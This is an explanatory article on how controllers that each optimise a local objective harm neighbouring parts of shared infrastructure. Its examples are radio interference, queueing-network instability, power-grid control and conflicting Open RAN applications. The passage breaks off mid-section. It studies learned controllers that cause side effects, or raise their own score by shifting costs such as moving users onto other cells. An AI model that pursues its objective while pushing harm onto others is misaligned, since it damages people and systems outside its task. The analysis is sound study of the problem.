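# How AI controllers that optimise one part of shared infrastructure can harm the rest

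## What does it mean for one controller to harm its neighbours?

Automatic controllers run much of our shared infrastructure. They set the transmission power of cellular base stations, switch power grid equipment on and off, time traffic lights and allocate machines to services on cloud platforms. A controller is a program or device that repeatedly measures a system and changes a setting in it. For example, a traffic-signal controller counts the cars waiting at its junction, computes how long the green light should last, switches the lights and counts again.

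Few of these controllers run a whole system. Each is built to improve a local objective, a measure it computes only from its own part of the system, such as the queue at one junction or the data rate of one radio cell. But the parts are rarely independent. Cars that leave one junction arrive at the next, and radio signals spread into neighbouring cells. Coupling is any path by which one controller's action changes what another controller measures or can achieve.

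*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) describes a wireless case in which the local and coupled parts are easy to separate. Each transmitter measures its own queue of waiting packets and picks a power level or a share of the bandwidth. Its queue depends only on its own actions and on the packets that happen to arrive. But the payoff from a transmission depends on what all the other transmitters do at the same moment, which the controller does not measure.

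The strength of coupling also varies. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities* (2025) simulates power control on 20 radio links. When interference was weak, the links were nearly independent and all the control schemes tested performed about equally well. When interference was strong, all the schemes performed worse and every transmitter ended up at maximum power.

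### Externalities and side effects

Economists use the term externality for a cost or benefit to others that the actor's own objective leaves out. The standard example is a polluting factory, which Helbling describes in *Externalities*, written for the International Monetary Fund. The factory's owner weighs the profit against the direct costs of production, but not against the illness or lost tourism nearby. The private cost is therefore lower than the cost to society, and the factory produces too much. Externalities can also be positive, as when other firms build on one company's research.

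Researchers in AI safety more often write about side effects, which are changes a controller makes to its environment that its objective doesn't cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that optimisation tends to produce them because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. A system that optimises such an objective may therefore disrupt the rest of the environment badly for a tiny gain on its task.

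A controller can sometimes harm its neighbours without gaining anything itself. *Distributed resource allocation in cognitive radio networks with a game learning approach* (2025) models radios that share frequencies and choose their own power. Each radio's capacity rises in steps, so several power levels can give exactly the same capacity. An objective based only on capacity gives a radio no reason to choose the lowest of these levels, even though that level causes the least interference. The paper adds a small correction to the objective that breaks the tie in favour of low power.

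A controller can cause harm even when its objective is reasonable. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that obeys the traffic rules and yields to pedestrians, but drives through a puddle at speed and soaks people on the pavement. They also point out that many side effects do not stop the system from completing its task, which makes them hard to find at the design stage. A controller can meet its target every day while damage builds up where it has no sensors.

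The two concepts overlap, but an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody, while a side effect is a change regardless of whom it affects. Amodei and colleagues call avoiding side effects "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities". They add that nobody needs to prevent a change that everyone affected welcomes. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) take up this remark and argue that a learning system should weigh its effects on other agents, and on passive processes such as waterways, because a change that helps one party may hurt another.

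### Two transmitters on one frequency

In a small example, two radio links, A and B, share a frequency. Each link has a transmitter and a receiver. A transmitter's signal reaches its own receiver with gain 1 (full strength) and the neighbour's receiver with cross-gain 0.5 (half strength), and each receiver also picks up noise of 0.1. Each transmitter can run only at power 0 or power 1. Each link's local objective is its own data rate, log2(1 + signal/(noise + interference)), in bits per second per hertz of bandwidth.

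If both transmit, each receiver gets a signal of 1 with 0.1 of noise and 0.5 of interference, so each rate is log2(1 + 1/0.6), or about 1.415. If B is silent, A's rate is log2(1 + 1/0.1), or about 3.459.

| Setting | Rate of A | Rate of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both transmit | 1.415 | 1.415 | 2.83 |
| Only A transmits | 3.459 | 0 | 3.459 |
| Only B transmits | 0 | 3.459 | 3.459 |
| Neither transmits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
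| They take turns, half the time each | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.459 |

A controller's best response is the action that best serves its own objective, given what the others are doing. Link A's best response is always to transmit, because it gets 1.415 instead of 0 if B is on, and 3.459 instead of 0 if B is off. The same holds for B, so both transmit. But when A switches on while B is transmitting, A gains 1.415 and B drops from 3.459 to 1.415. B's loss of about 2.04 is the externality, and because it exceeds A's gain, the total falls by 0.63, or 18 per cent.

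Taking turns would give each link 22 per cent more than it gets when both transmit. Neither link can bring this about alone, because a link that unilaterally falls silent gets nothing. Each link could also add 1.415 to its own rate by breaking the agreement and transmitting during its silent turns. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (Leshem and Zehavi, 2009), a tutorial on such problems, relates losses of this kind to the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each player's best response leaves both worse off than cooperation would. The loss is usually called the price of anarchy.

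Restricting the power to 0 or 1 does not bias the result, because no intermediate setting gives a higher total. *Power Control for Sum Rate Maximization on Interference Channels* (Ul Hassan, Yuen and colleagues, 2014) reports earlier proofs that two links, each with its own power limit, always reach the highest total when both transmit at full power or when one does and the other is silent.

The strength of the coupling, however, matters a good deal. With a cross-gain of 0.1, each link gets about 2.58 when both transmit, for a total of 5.17, well above the total from taking turns. Each link still harms the other, but the harm is smaller than its own gain, so the best response is also best for the pair. Above a cross-gain of about 0.33, taking turns gives the higher total.

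Laufer, Leshem and Messer, in *Game theoretic aspects of distributed spectral coordination with application to DSL networks*, derived boundaries of this kind for broadband modems whose telephone lines run in the same cable and leak signal into one another. In their model two modems have two frequency bands. Each modem can spread its power over both bands by a fixed procedure, in whatever way best suits the noise it measures, or it can keep to a band of its own. Below a certain cross-gain, spreading is best for everyone. Above it the modems are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above a higher boundary in a game of "chicken", where the best reply to an aggressive neighbour is to give way. With noise at a tenth of the signal, their formulas place the boundaries at about 0.23 and 0.55, so a cross-gain of 0.5 falls inside the dilemma. (The lower boundary is below 0.33 because a modem that uses both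 bands has to split its power between them.)

Would a controller that learns from experience avoid the trap? Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. The state is the situation in which the controller finds itself, such as the number of packets in its queue. An action is a setting it can choose, here power 0 or 1. The reward is the number it receives afterwards, here its own data rate. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, possibly with some randomness. The value of an action, or Q-value, is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy from then on:

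Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Given accurate Q-values for the best policy, the controller only has to pick the action with the highest one.

Suppose link A learns this way and counts only the immediate reward (γ = 0), while link B transmits at random half the time. A's Q-value for transmitting is the average of 1.415 and 3.459, about 2.44, and its Q-value for staying silent is 0. More training will make A's estimates of these values more precise, but it cannot reverse their order, because neither value includes B's loss of 2.04.

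### A smaller total, or a cost that moves

Measuring a harm requires a baseline to compare against. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning systems, most approaches to side effects use inaction as the baseline, meaning what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Against that baseline, B loses 2.04 when A transmits. If the baseline is turn-taking instead, B loses only about 0.31 when both links transmit all the time. Both figures are correct, and the choice of baseline can easily decide an argument about who owes what to whom.

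Harm that lowers the total is different from harm that only transfers a benefit from one party to another. Suppose the links have been taking turns and A then gets the frequency permanently. A's rate doubles and B's falls to zero, but the total stays at 3.459. Leshem and Zehavi describe the general form of this as a constant-sum game, in which the payoffs always add up to the same number, so with two players, whatever one gains the other loses. Many effects that work through prices are similar. A large buyer who pushes up a price makes the other buyers pay more, but the sellers receive that money. Factory smoke is different because nobody gains the health that the neighbours lose.

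A study that reports only the total for a network will miss a pure transfer, however severe the loss to one party. Reporting only a single victim's loss does not show whether the system as a whole lost anything. Protecting B by keeping A silent takes 1.415 from A, so someone has to decide whose loss counts for more, and when the totals are equal, comparing them gives no basis for choosing.

### Who owns the controllers

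If one company owns both transmitters, it bears the whole loss of 0.63 and has the authority to end it, by imposing a schedule or rewriting the objectives. The difficulty is mostly in noticing the loss. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) remark in *Rethinking Optimization* that even groups inside an organisation can suffer externalities if it leaves their input out of the optimisation, and the same is true of two controllers owned by one company.

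When the parts have different owners, nobody has both the motive and the authority to prevent the harm. Laufer and colleagues analyse a one-sided case, which they call the "bully" game, from the telephone network, where the law can oblige an established operator to lease lines to competitors. Modems on short lines from a street cabinet drown out modems on long lines from the exchange, which cannot respond. In their simplified model, the strong modem could keep exactly the same data rate and cause less interference by moving power into a band that the weak modem cannot use. Some of the harm could therefore be avoided by using some extra power, but the strong modem's objective doesn't reward doing so.

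Radio has a long history of disputes between owners. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2010), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, recount how the economist Ronald Coase compared two ways of limiting such spillovers. A government can restrict who transmits what, or owners of frequencies can achieve the same through prices. Helbling notes that bargains between the parties require clear property rights, low transaction costs and no hidden information. Controllers that measure only their own queues and payoffs arguably do not meet the last condition.

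Some people have no controller at all, like the pedestrian beside the puddle. Nokhiz and colleagues use the term "external stakeholders" for people whom an optimisation affects only indirectly. An engineer could add B's objective to A's, but no controller's objective includes the pedestrian's wet clothes, so even a scheme that maximised the sum of all the controllers' objectives would leave them out.

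### Learned, rule-based and simple controllers

Besides changing a controller's objective, engineers can restrain it with an impact penalty or a shield. An impact penalty lowers the reward in proportion to how much an action changes things beyond the task. A shield blocks or replaces any action that could break a stated safety rule. Whether either fits depends on the kind of controller. A penalty can alter what a learned controller does, but a relay that disconnects equipment below a certain voltage has no reward to lower, so an engineer has to change its threshold or delay.

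The distinction also affects what a piece of evidence can support. A learned controller gets its policy from training and may keep adjusting it in operation. A rule-based controller, such as the one in the broadband modems, follows a procedure that engineers wrote. Simple protection logic takes one fixed action when one measurement crosses a limit. The losses in the two-transmitter example don't require learning, because a transmitter with its power stuck at 1 would do the same damage. An incident with protection relays can therefore show that local settings and coupling are enough to cause harm. It is much weaker evidence about learned controllers, which may find better arrangements than a fixed rule allows, or worse ones that no engineer would have written. Learned controllers also change their behaviour while their neighbours are changing theirs.

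*Decentralized Spatial Reuse Optimization in Wi-Fi* (Wilhelmi, Bellalta and colleagues, 2026) directly compares fixed standard settings at full power with two kinds of learned controller. Such comparisons are rare, though this one was done only in simulation and with only two Wi-Fi networks. One controller mostly repeats whichever setting has given its own network the best results so far. The other uses a method called regret matching, which estimates after each round what the controller would have gained from a different setting.

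With the access points five metres apart, both networks could transmit at full power simultaneously once they became less sensitive to each other's signals. The same settings served both the local and total goals, and both learned controllers beat the roughly 60 megabits per second of the fixed settings. At four metres, full-power transmissions collided, and the best arrangement was for both networks to use lower power. The controller that repeats its best setting stayed at the level of the fixed settings, while regret matching reached more than 80 megabits per second.

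So "learned" covers controllers that behave very differently in the same surroundings, and the cause of the difference is not entirely clear. When the regret-matching controller estimates the reward of an unused setting, it cuts the estimate to a quarter if the setting would silence a neighbour whose signal the controller ignores. Some of its advantage may come from that allowance for the neighbour rather than from the learning method.

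## Why can controllers that each work well alone fail together?

The loss between the two transmitters appears as soon as both switch on, then stays constant. Many other failures between controllers depend on timing. A controller may act on an old measurement, act at the same moment as a thousand others, or push a neighbour over a limit. An engineer who tests each controller separately will often find nothing wrong, because the rest of the system does not react during the test.

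### Four mechanisms

The two transmitters are an example of cost shifting, in which a controller takes an action that improves its own measure but worsens a neighbour's. This can happen whenever the two are coupled and the controller's objective leaves out the neighbour's loss. For instance, a traffic signal can clear its own queue by sending cars into a junction that is already full. The problem can arise even when there are no delays, and better measurements do not prevent it.

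In opposing feedback with delay, controllers keep undoing one another's corrections. Suppose two neighbouring radio cells, A and B, should have equal numbers of users. When A has more, A's controller shrinks A's coverage area and B's controller expands B's. At each step, each controller removes half of the gap it measures, but the measurement is one step old. If only one controller is running, a gap of 100 users goes 100, 100, 50, 0, −25, −25 and soon settles near zero (a minus sign means B has more). If both are running, the gap cycles through 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 forever.

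Without the delay, the two half-corrections would add up to the full correction and close the gap in one step. The swings occur because the combined reaction is too strong for measurements that old, and a third controller of the same kind would make the swings grow. If the controllers also have different targets, no setting satisfies both, and each may keep reversing the other's changes until one reaches a limit. Researchers have measured an oscillation between independent applications on a 5G testbed.

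Herding can occur even when no single controller has a noticeable effect on any other. Say 100 clients each send one job a minute to either of two servers, and each server can process 60 jobs a minute. Every minute, a monitor announces which server was less busy. If only one client follows the announcement, it gets faster service and disturbs nobody. If all 100 follow it, they overload one server and leave the other idle, even though the two servers together have enough capacity for everyone, and a minute later they all switch. Herding requires a common signal, similar responses to it, and enough controllers for their joint response to exceed a capacity or change what the signal measures.

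In a cascade, one controller's reaction triggers the next. For example, three parallel power lines might each have a relay that disconnects the line if it carries more than 100 megawatts. If each line carries 80 megawatts and a fault removes one, the other two must carry 120 each, so their relays disconnect them too. The whole supply is lost, even though every relay protected its own line correctly. If each line had carried 60 megawatts, the remaining two would carry 90 each and stay connected. A cascade therefore requires controllers that act at a threshold, and a reaction by one that shifts enough load to push the next past its threshold.

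### Two stations that block each other

When controllers shift problems onto other parts of a system and feedback is delayed, queues can grow without limit even if the system has plenty of capacity. *Dynamic instabilities and stabilization methods in distributed real-time scheduling of manufacturing systems* (Kumar and Seidman, 1990) gives early examples from factory scheduling. In these examples, material flows in a cycle between machines that follow certain separate scheduling rules, and the storage space needed between them has no upper bound, even if the machines can switch between types of part instantly.

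The simplest well-known version is the Rybko-Stolyar network, published in 1992 by the two mathematicians it is named after. It has two stations and two flows of jobs. Jobs in flow A go through station 1 and then station 2, and jobs in flow B go through them in the reverse order. One job per unit of time arrives in each flow. Each job takes 0.1 units of time at its first station and 0.6 at its second, so each station receives 0.7 units of work per unit of time and should be idle 30 per cent of the time.

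Both stations are rule-based controllers that always serve jobs about to leave before jobs that have just entered. This rule is reasonable for a station judged on how many jobs it finishes. But *From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks* (2012) notes that it can make the network unstable even though neither station has too much work.

The following calculation traces one cycle, starting with 100 jobs of flow A waiting to enter station 1. It averages out the randomness and treats jobs as a continuous fluid.

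| Time | A, entering station 1 | A, leaving via station 2 | B, entering station 2 | B, leaving via station 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 93 | 11 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 167 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 139 |
| 375 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Station 1 has no exit jobs at first, so it processes the waiting A jobs at 10 per unit of time. They pile up at station 2, which can finish only 1.67 per unit of time. Because A's exit jobs have priority there, station 2 serves no B jobs until time 150. By then, 150 B jobs are waiting to enter.

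Meanwhile, station 1 is mostly idle after time 11. It spends a tenth of its time on new A arrivals and receives no exit jobs, because station 2 is holding back all of flow B. At time 150, station 2 releases the B jobs in a burst. They pile up at station 1, where they have priority, and block flow A until time 375. The next cycle then starts with a queue of 225 instead of the original 100.

Over the whole cycle, station 1 works for 250 units of time and station 2 for 187.5, but each needs to work for 262.5 to keep up with arrivals. Both fall short because each station's priority rule leaves the other idle for part of the cycle.

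*A Hierarchical Approach to Robust Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks* (Zhao, Gurvich and Hasenbein, 2023) uses the term virtual station for a set of job types when only one of them can be in service at a time. The two exit types form such a set, because station 2 sends no B jobs to station 1 while it serves A's exit jobs, and station 1 likewise sends no A jobs to station 2 while it serves B's exit jobs. Together the exit jobs need 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 units of work per unit of time, but the virtual station can supply only 1. If exit service takes m units of time, a queue grows by a factor of m/(1 − m) in each half-cycle. The factor is 1.5 for m = 0.6, and it exceeds 1 exactly when the two exit types together need more than 1 unit of work per unit of time.

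Changing the priority rule at station 1 would fix the problem. If the station served entering jobs first, they would take up 0.1 of its time and leave 0.9 for exit jobs, which need only 0.6. Flow A would then reach station 2 at a steady rate, and station 2 could keep its old rule. One station can therefore repair the whole network by acting alone, whereas neither transmitter could solve its problem that way. However, station 1's measure of finished jobs does not show that its own priority rule is part of the cause.

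Testing may not reveal the problem either. *Stability of Open Multiclass Queueing Networks via Fluid Models* (Dai, 2000) reports simulations of a larger network, with three rule-based stations whose workloads are 90, 90 and 30 per cent of capacity. Arrival and service times were constant. When the network started empty, the average queue at each station stayed below half a job for 100,000 units of time. When it started with two jobs, the average queues at the two heavily loaded stations reached about 4,500 and 8,300 over the same period and were still growing, even though those stations were busy only 74 and 79 per cent of the time.

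Similar behaviour is possible in radio networks. *Backlog-Based Random Access in Wireless* analyses transmitters that become more active as their own queues grow, and finds that a more aggressive response can hold the network in inefficient states for long periods and make it unstable. Ata and Li (2026) use the Rybko-Stolyar network as a test case in *Dynamic Control of a Make-to-Order Manufacturing System under Throughput Time Constraints*. Their neural-network method sets prices, work schedules and outsourcing for the whole network, so no station has to choose its rule alone.

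### Exchanging plans without sharing an objective

If controllers fail because they react to one another too late, exchanging plans in advance seems a natural remedy. Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues (2008), in *Distributed MPC Strategies With Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control*, tested this in simulation with model predictive control. Such a controller uses a model of the system to predict the results of possible sequences of future actions. It picks the sequence that scores best on its objective function, carries out only the first action, and repeats the calculation at the next step with new measurements. Engineers write both the model and the objective function, so these controllers optimise but do not learn.

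The study compares two ways of using exchanged plans. Let φᵢ be the local cost of controller i, and let uᵢ be its plan. In communication-based control, each controller takes the latest plans of the others as given and solves

minimise φᵢ(u₁, …, uᵢ, …, u_M) by choosing uᵢ.

In cooperation-based control, each controller receives the same plans and still chooses only its own actions, but it solves

minimise w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Mφ_M by choosing uᵢ,

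where the weights w are positive and add up to 1. In both versions the controllers can go through several rounds of optimising and exchanging plans before they act.

The application is frequency control in a large power grid, which operators divide into areas connected by tie lines. When demand rises in one area, the frequency dips and power flows in from the neighbours. Each area's controller adjusts its generators to bring the frequency and the tie-line flows back to their planned values. Venkat and colleagues simulated sudden 25 per cent changes in demand and added up the deviations and the control effort into a single score, where lower is better. The table shows how much higher the score was than with one central controller for the whole grid.

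| Simulated grid | Exchanged plans, local objectives | Exchanged plans, shared objective, 1 round | Exchanged plans, shared objective, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two areas | 18% | 0.3% | about 0 |
| Four areas | unstable | 26% | 4% |
| Two areas, with a device that adjusts the tie line | 211% | 28% | 2% |

In the four-area grid, demand rose in area 2 and fell in area 3. When each controller had its own local objective, the generator settings in these two areas jumped repeatedly between their upper and lower limits, and the grid never settled. One round of exchange was enough to stabilise the grid when the controllers shared an objective.

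Exchanging plans did have some value. In the first two-area grid, the conventional rule-based frequency control scored 39.26 (lower is better), compared with 15.82 for the controllers with local objectives and 13.38 for the central controller. The conventional control took more than 400 seconds to restore the tie-line flow, while the central controller took about 100. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because such a large change in demand would in practice trigger emergency measures such as cutting off customers. The researchers chose a change of this size to push the controllers against their limits.

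The instability arises when each controller responds to the other's change with a larger one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each controller's action is a best response to the others. Suppose that for each unit one controller moves away from the equilibrium, the other's best response is to move 1.5 units in the opposite direction. A deviation of 1 then grows to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 in successive rounds, even though each controller has accurate information about the other's latest plan. A longer report of the same title, by Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues (2006), plots a case of this kind with two controllers. An equilibrium exists, but the exchanged plans move away from it until they hit the limits on the controls.

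Smaller steps can sometimes stop plans from diverging like this. The cooperative controllers move only part of the way towards each new plan, so some of their advantage in the four-area grid may come from these smaller steps rather than from the shared objective. But smaller steps would only bring controllers with local objectives to a Nash equilibrium. Venkat and colleagues point out that this usually differs from a Pareto optimum, a state in which no controller can do better without another doing worse. Instability cannot explain the 18 and 211 per cent losses, because they occurred in grids that did settle.

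Controllers with local objectives can still harm each other when they share information. In the two-transmitter example, if link A receives B's plan in advance, A can predict its own data rate exactly. Its best response is still to transmit, because B's loss appears only in φ_B, which A does not minimise.

Sharing an objective requires much more than sharing plans. Each controller needs the cost functions of the other areas and a model of how its own actions affect them, and someone has to choose the weights in the shared objective. The proof that cooperation keeps the grid stable also assumes that the model matches the real grid.

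### Stable but inefficient

A system that settles down can still waste a large part of its capacity. The price of anarchy measures this waste as the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. For a benefit, such as a data rate, it is the highest achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. For the two transmitters, it is 3.459/2.83, or about 1.22.

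A standard illustration has 1,000 drivers and two roads between the same towns. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. In equilibrium everyone takes the short road and needs 60 minutes. If half the drivers took each road, those on the wide road would still need 60 minutes but those on the short road would need only 30, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or about 1.33.

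Nobody would be worse off with the even split, but it would not last. A driver who moves from the wide road to the short one saves 30 minutes and delays each of the 500 drivers already there by 0.06 minutes, which also adds up to 30 minutes. Every further driver who switches delays the others by more in total than he or she saves, but switching still saves that driver time until the short road is full.

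The equilibrium is also stable. If 100 drivers try the wide road, the short road takes only 54 minutes, so they switch back. An operator watching for oscillations or growing queues would see nothing unusual, because travel times are constant. To find the loss, the operator would have to compare the current arrangement with one that the drivers never try.

### When is independent control safe?

Weak coupling is the most intuitive safeguard. If each controller's best response moves by only 0.5 units for every unit the other moves, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, until the controllers settle into an equilibrium. That equilibrium may still be slightly inefficient, but the possible loss shrinks as the coupling weakens. For the two transmitters, it fell to zero at a cross-gain of 0.1.

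Engineers can also design local controllers to tolerate a limited amount of coupling. In *Low-Complexity Distributed Predictive Automatic Generation Control with Guaranteed Properties*, Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden have each area's controller treat the power that neighbours send over the tie lines as a disturbance to reject. If the parameters are chosen in advance by a set procedure, the method guarantees stability and keeps the controls within their limits. The paper demonstrates this on a four-area example, so local controllers need not destabilise a grid of that size. The method does not guarantee that their joint result is the best one for the grid.

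Potential games offer a different kind of protection. In such a game, when one controller alone changes its action, a single function shared by all the controllers, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that controller's own objective. Every improvement for any controller therefore moves the potential in the same direction. If the controllers have a finite number of actions and take turns to improve, they cannot cycle through the same actions forever and must eventually reach an equilibrium.

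However, clients choosing between two equally fast servers herd only if they all switch together. The choice is a potential game, so clients who switch one at a time settle at 50 on each server. The equilibrium may also be poor. The choice between the two roads is a potential game too, but its potential is lowest when everyone takes the short road, while total travel time is lowest when traffic splits evenly. Independent control is both stable and efficient only if the same allocation optimises both the potential and the performance of the whole system.

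Having controllers act at different speeds protects against delayed feedback. In the two-cell radio example, one controller on its own brings a gap of 100 users to within about six after seven steps. If the second controller acts only every ten steps, almost nothing is left for it to correct. This works if the fast controller settles for every setting the slow one may apply, and if the slow one actually waits. It does not prevent controllers from shifting harm onto others, since a transmitter that is adjusted slowly still interferes with its neighbour.

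The layout of a queueing network can guarantee that it stays stable. A network is feedforward if jobs never go back to affect an earlier station, either directly or through other flows. Zhao and colleagues note that feedforward networks remain stable under any rule that keeps stations working whenever they have jobs, provided that no station has more work than it can handle. A single station is stable under the same conditions, so each half of the Rybko-Stolyar network passes a test on its own.

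Spare capacity can compensate for an unfavourable layout. In *Queuing Networks*, Le Boudec describes a line in which each job alternates between two stations, making five visits in all. The line can be unstable with the stations loaded to 0.8 and 0.7 of their capacity, but it is stable if the work for all five visits adds up to less than 1 per unit of time. At least one station is working whenever any job remains, so the stations finish work faster than it arrives and the backlog shrinks. By the same argument, the Rybko-Stolyar network is stable if arrivals in each flow fall from 1 to below about 0.71 per unit of time. This test is stricter than necessary, since the virtual station has enough capacity for any arrival rate below 0.83.

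Researchers have fully worked out when two-station networks are stable under every rule that avoids needless idling, but Zhao and colleagues report that no general answer exists for more than two stations. They simplify the problem by considering only rules in which each station's decisions depend on its own queues. Their sufficient conditions for stability then need to be checked only for strict priority rules, the extreme cases of that family.

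## What happens when independent applications steer the same cellular network?

Each base station in a cellular network usually has several antennas that point in different directions, and each antenna serves an area called a cell. Each cell splits its bandwidth into resource blocks, narrow strips of radio spectrum that a scheduler assigns to phones about a thousand times a second. A phone's download speed depends on how many blocks it gets and how much data each block can carry.

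Bouton, Farooq and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mobile Networks*, use a simple formula for a 4G network, where a block is 180 kilohertz wide:

data rate = (blocks in the cell ÷ phones in the cell) × 180 kHz × log2(1 + signal/(noise + interference))

The last factor is the data rate from the two-transmitter example. With a signal of 10 and noise of 0.5, a rise in a neighbouring cell's interference from 2 to 4.5 cuts each block's rate from about 418 to 285 kilobits per second.

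One common cause of such a change is antenna tilt, the angle at which an antenna points below the horizon. An antenna with little tilt sends its beam far, which helps the cell's distant users but causes interference in the next cell. Increasing the tilt concentrates the signal near the mast and may leave people at the edge of the cell without coverage. Transmission power involves a similar trade-off, since more power strengthens both the cell's signal and the interference in neighbouring cells.

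Cells also affect each other through the number of phones they serve. In Bouton and colleagues' model, every phone connects to the antenna with the strongest signal at its location. If one cell tilts its beam down, phones at its edge may switch to a neighbour. If five phones join a neighbour that was sharing 50 blocks among 10 phones, each phone's share there falls from 5 blocks to about 3.3. A controller that counts only the average data rate in its own cell could raise its score by moving distant users to other cells.

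A handover moves a phone's connection from one cell to another. Operators can bias the signal-strength comparison that triggers handovers so that phones leave a crowded cell early. They also save energy by putting lightly used cells to sleep. *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (Kumar, 2026) simulates seven cells in which light sleep uses 60 per cent of the normal energy and leaves 70 per cent of the capacity, while deep sleep uses 30 per cent and leaves 35 per cent. A single learned controller for all seven cells cut energy use by about 41 per cent in normal traffic, but by only 10.5 per cent in heavy traffic, where it gave up savings to protect service.

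### Tilt controllers designed together

In the early 2020s, researchers at the equipment maker Ericsson trained groups of tilt controllers that took their neighbours into account. Bouton and colleagues gave each cell its own learned controller, with 16 possible tilts. They then drew a coordination graph, which links two antennas if they can interfere with each other. For every linked pair, a neural network estimates a joint Q-value, the reward to expect from each combination of the two tilts. The value of a setting for the whole network is the sum over all linked pairs:

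Q = sum of Qᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ, aᵢ, aⱼ)

where s is what a cell measures and a is the tilt it chooses.

Even 27 cells have about 3 × 10³² possible combinations of tilts, which is too many to try, so the cells exchange messages instead. Each message gives the best value that the sender's side of the network could reach for each tilt the receiving neighbour might choose. The cells repeat this until the numbers stop changing or they reach a limit on the number of rounds, and then each picks the tilt with the highest total. If the graph contains loops, the result is only approximately the best.

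In simulated networks of up to 207 cells, this method gave a higher reward per cell than controllers that learned independently, and its lead grew with the size of the network. The learned values also made physical sense, as they were low when two neighbouring antennas both pointed up, which causes interference, or both pointed down, which leaves a gap in coverage. The method failed to learn a good solution when every cell was linked to every other.

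*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues, 2023) measures how much antenna controllers gain by taking neighbouring cells into account. The controllers change an antenna's tilt by one degree at a time. Their reward depends on the share of traffic with good coverage and quality, minus congestion, and gives equal weight to the cell itself and the average of its neighbours. In 300 simulated test cases, the share of good traffic rose by 31.6 per cent with these controllers, by 27.6 per cent when the researchers removed the neighbours from the controllers' measurements and rewards, and by 16.3 per cent with a rule-based system.

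Including the neighbours had a real but fairly small benefit. Mendo and colleagues suggest that a cell's own signal quality already contains information about interference from its neighbours. This only partly explains why the benefit was small, because signal quality reflects the interference a cell receives and not the interference it causes. The comparison also removed the neighbours from the measurements and the rewards together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from knowing about them and how much from counting their losses. Other teams have penalised interference in each cell's reward or added shields that block unsafe antenna tilts.

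### Applications from different vendors

All these designs assume that one team writes every controller. Open RAN, an approach to building radio access networks (RANs), drops this assumption. A RAN is the part of a cellular network that connects phones to the operator's central systems. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, publishes specifications that let an operator combine equipment and software from different vendors.

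The control software consists of two kinds of application, each with its own platform. Those called xApps act at intervals of 10 milliseconds to one second, for instance to assign resource blocks. Those called rApps act more slowly and often set policies for the xApps. Either kind may be learned or rule-based. An operator can buy an energy-saving application from one company and a handover application from another, and neither company needs to know what the other's product does.

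The Alliance distinguishes direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter. Ericsson's *The benefits of rApps for RAN automation* gives an example in which one rApp adjusts power and tilt to fill coverage gaps while another changes the same settings to add capacity in busy city areas.

An indirect conflict occurs when applications adjust different parameters that affect the same measure. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) gives an example in which one application adjusts handovers and power to prevent dropped calls. Another tilts the antennas to improve coverage, which causes more calls to drop.

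Implicit conflicts arise from dependencies that are hard to foresee. Wadud and colleagues describe a case in which one application moves phones from a crowded cell into neighbouring cells, while another lowers the power of those cells to save energy because they are not busy. The phones then receive a weak signal, and more handovers fail.

Wadud and colleagues say the official definitions make indirect and implicit conflicts hard to tell apart. In practice, the types of conflict differ in how an operator can find them. Comparing lists of parameters reveals a direct conflict, and mapping which parameters affect which measures reveals an indirect one. An implicit conflict may appear only when the applications run together.

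### Two controllers and one pool of blocks

In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (September 2026), Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran two controllers together on a testbed. The paper is about AI agents, but both controllers follow simple fixed rules. The researchers chose these so that they could attribute any problems to the interaction rather than to a complicated decision method.

The testbed runs a complete 5G network in software on one server, with two simulated phones, a simulated radio link and one cell of 51 resource blocks. Each phone belongs to its own network slice, a share of the network with its own service target. Slice 1 should have a delay of at most 18 milliseconds, and slice 2 should receive at least 8 megabits per second. A quota limits the blocks each slice can use, and a cap limits the total. If the quotas add up to more than the cap, the software shrinks them proportionally.

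Every five seconds, the latency controller adds two blocks to slice 1's quota if the delay is too long, and two to slice 2's quota if that slice's throughput is too low. The energy controller lowers the cap by two blocks if less than 72 per cent of it is in use, and raises it by two if more than 92 per cent is. The two controllers can work against each other. A larger quota for slice 1 creates spare capacity, which the energy controller removes by lowering the cap. The delay then rises again, and the latency controller adds more blocks.

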